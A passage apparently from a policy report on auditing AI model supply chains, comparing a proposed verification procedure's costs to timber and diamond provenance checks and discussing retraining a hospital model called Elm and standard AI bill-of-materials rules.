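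| Document check | Lumber Liquidators kept importing after an employee noticed an impossible origin | 1 day, $800 |
| Examination | Genuine diamond certificates travelled with the wrong stones | 3 days, $2,400 |
| Decision | One Kimberley member could block any finding | 1 day, $800 |
| Repeat tests | Government controls on diamonds ended at the cutter | 2 days a year, $1,600 |
| Appeal, if needed | Most wood shipments that failed an isotope test could be honest | 5 days, $4,000 |

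Without an appeal, the vendor would spend $8,000, or 2% of a $400,000 contract. On a $40,000 contract, the same work would cost 20% of the price, and many small developers would not bid. If they also had to pay an $8,000 examiner's fee, the total would be 40%. Checks on small purchases should therefore stop after the first two steps unless something looks wrong, but a few purchases chosen at random should get a full examination.

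Replacing the teacher would add little to the vendor's costs. Two million new answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $2,000 at $2 per million tokens. If Elm has 3 billion weights, training it on them for ten passes would take about 125 chip-hours, or $375. The vendor would spend far more on testing the new Elm before patients use it.

The procedure also depends on everyone using the same form. Friedman and Leiserson warn that suppliers would otherwise have to present similar data in a different format for each customer. The legislation they suggest would give an official 540 days to set the minimum contents of an AI-BOM and another 180 days to require one in contracts. Even if Congress had passed such a law in December 2026, the hospital might not receive a standard declaration until the end of 2028.
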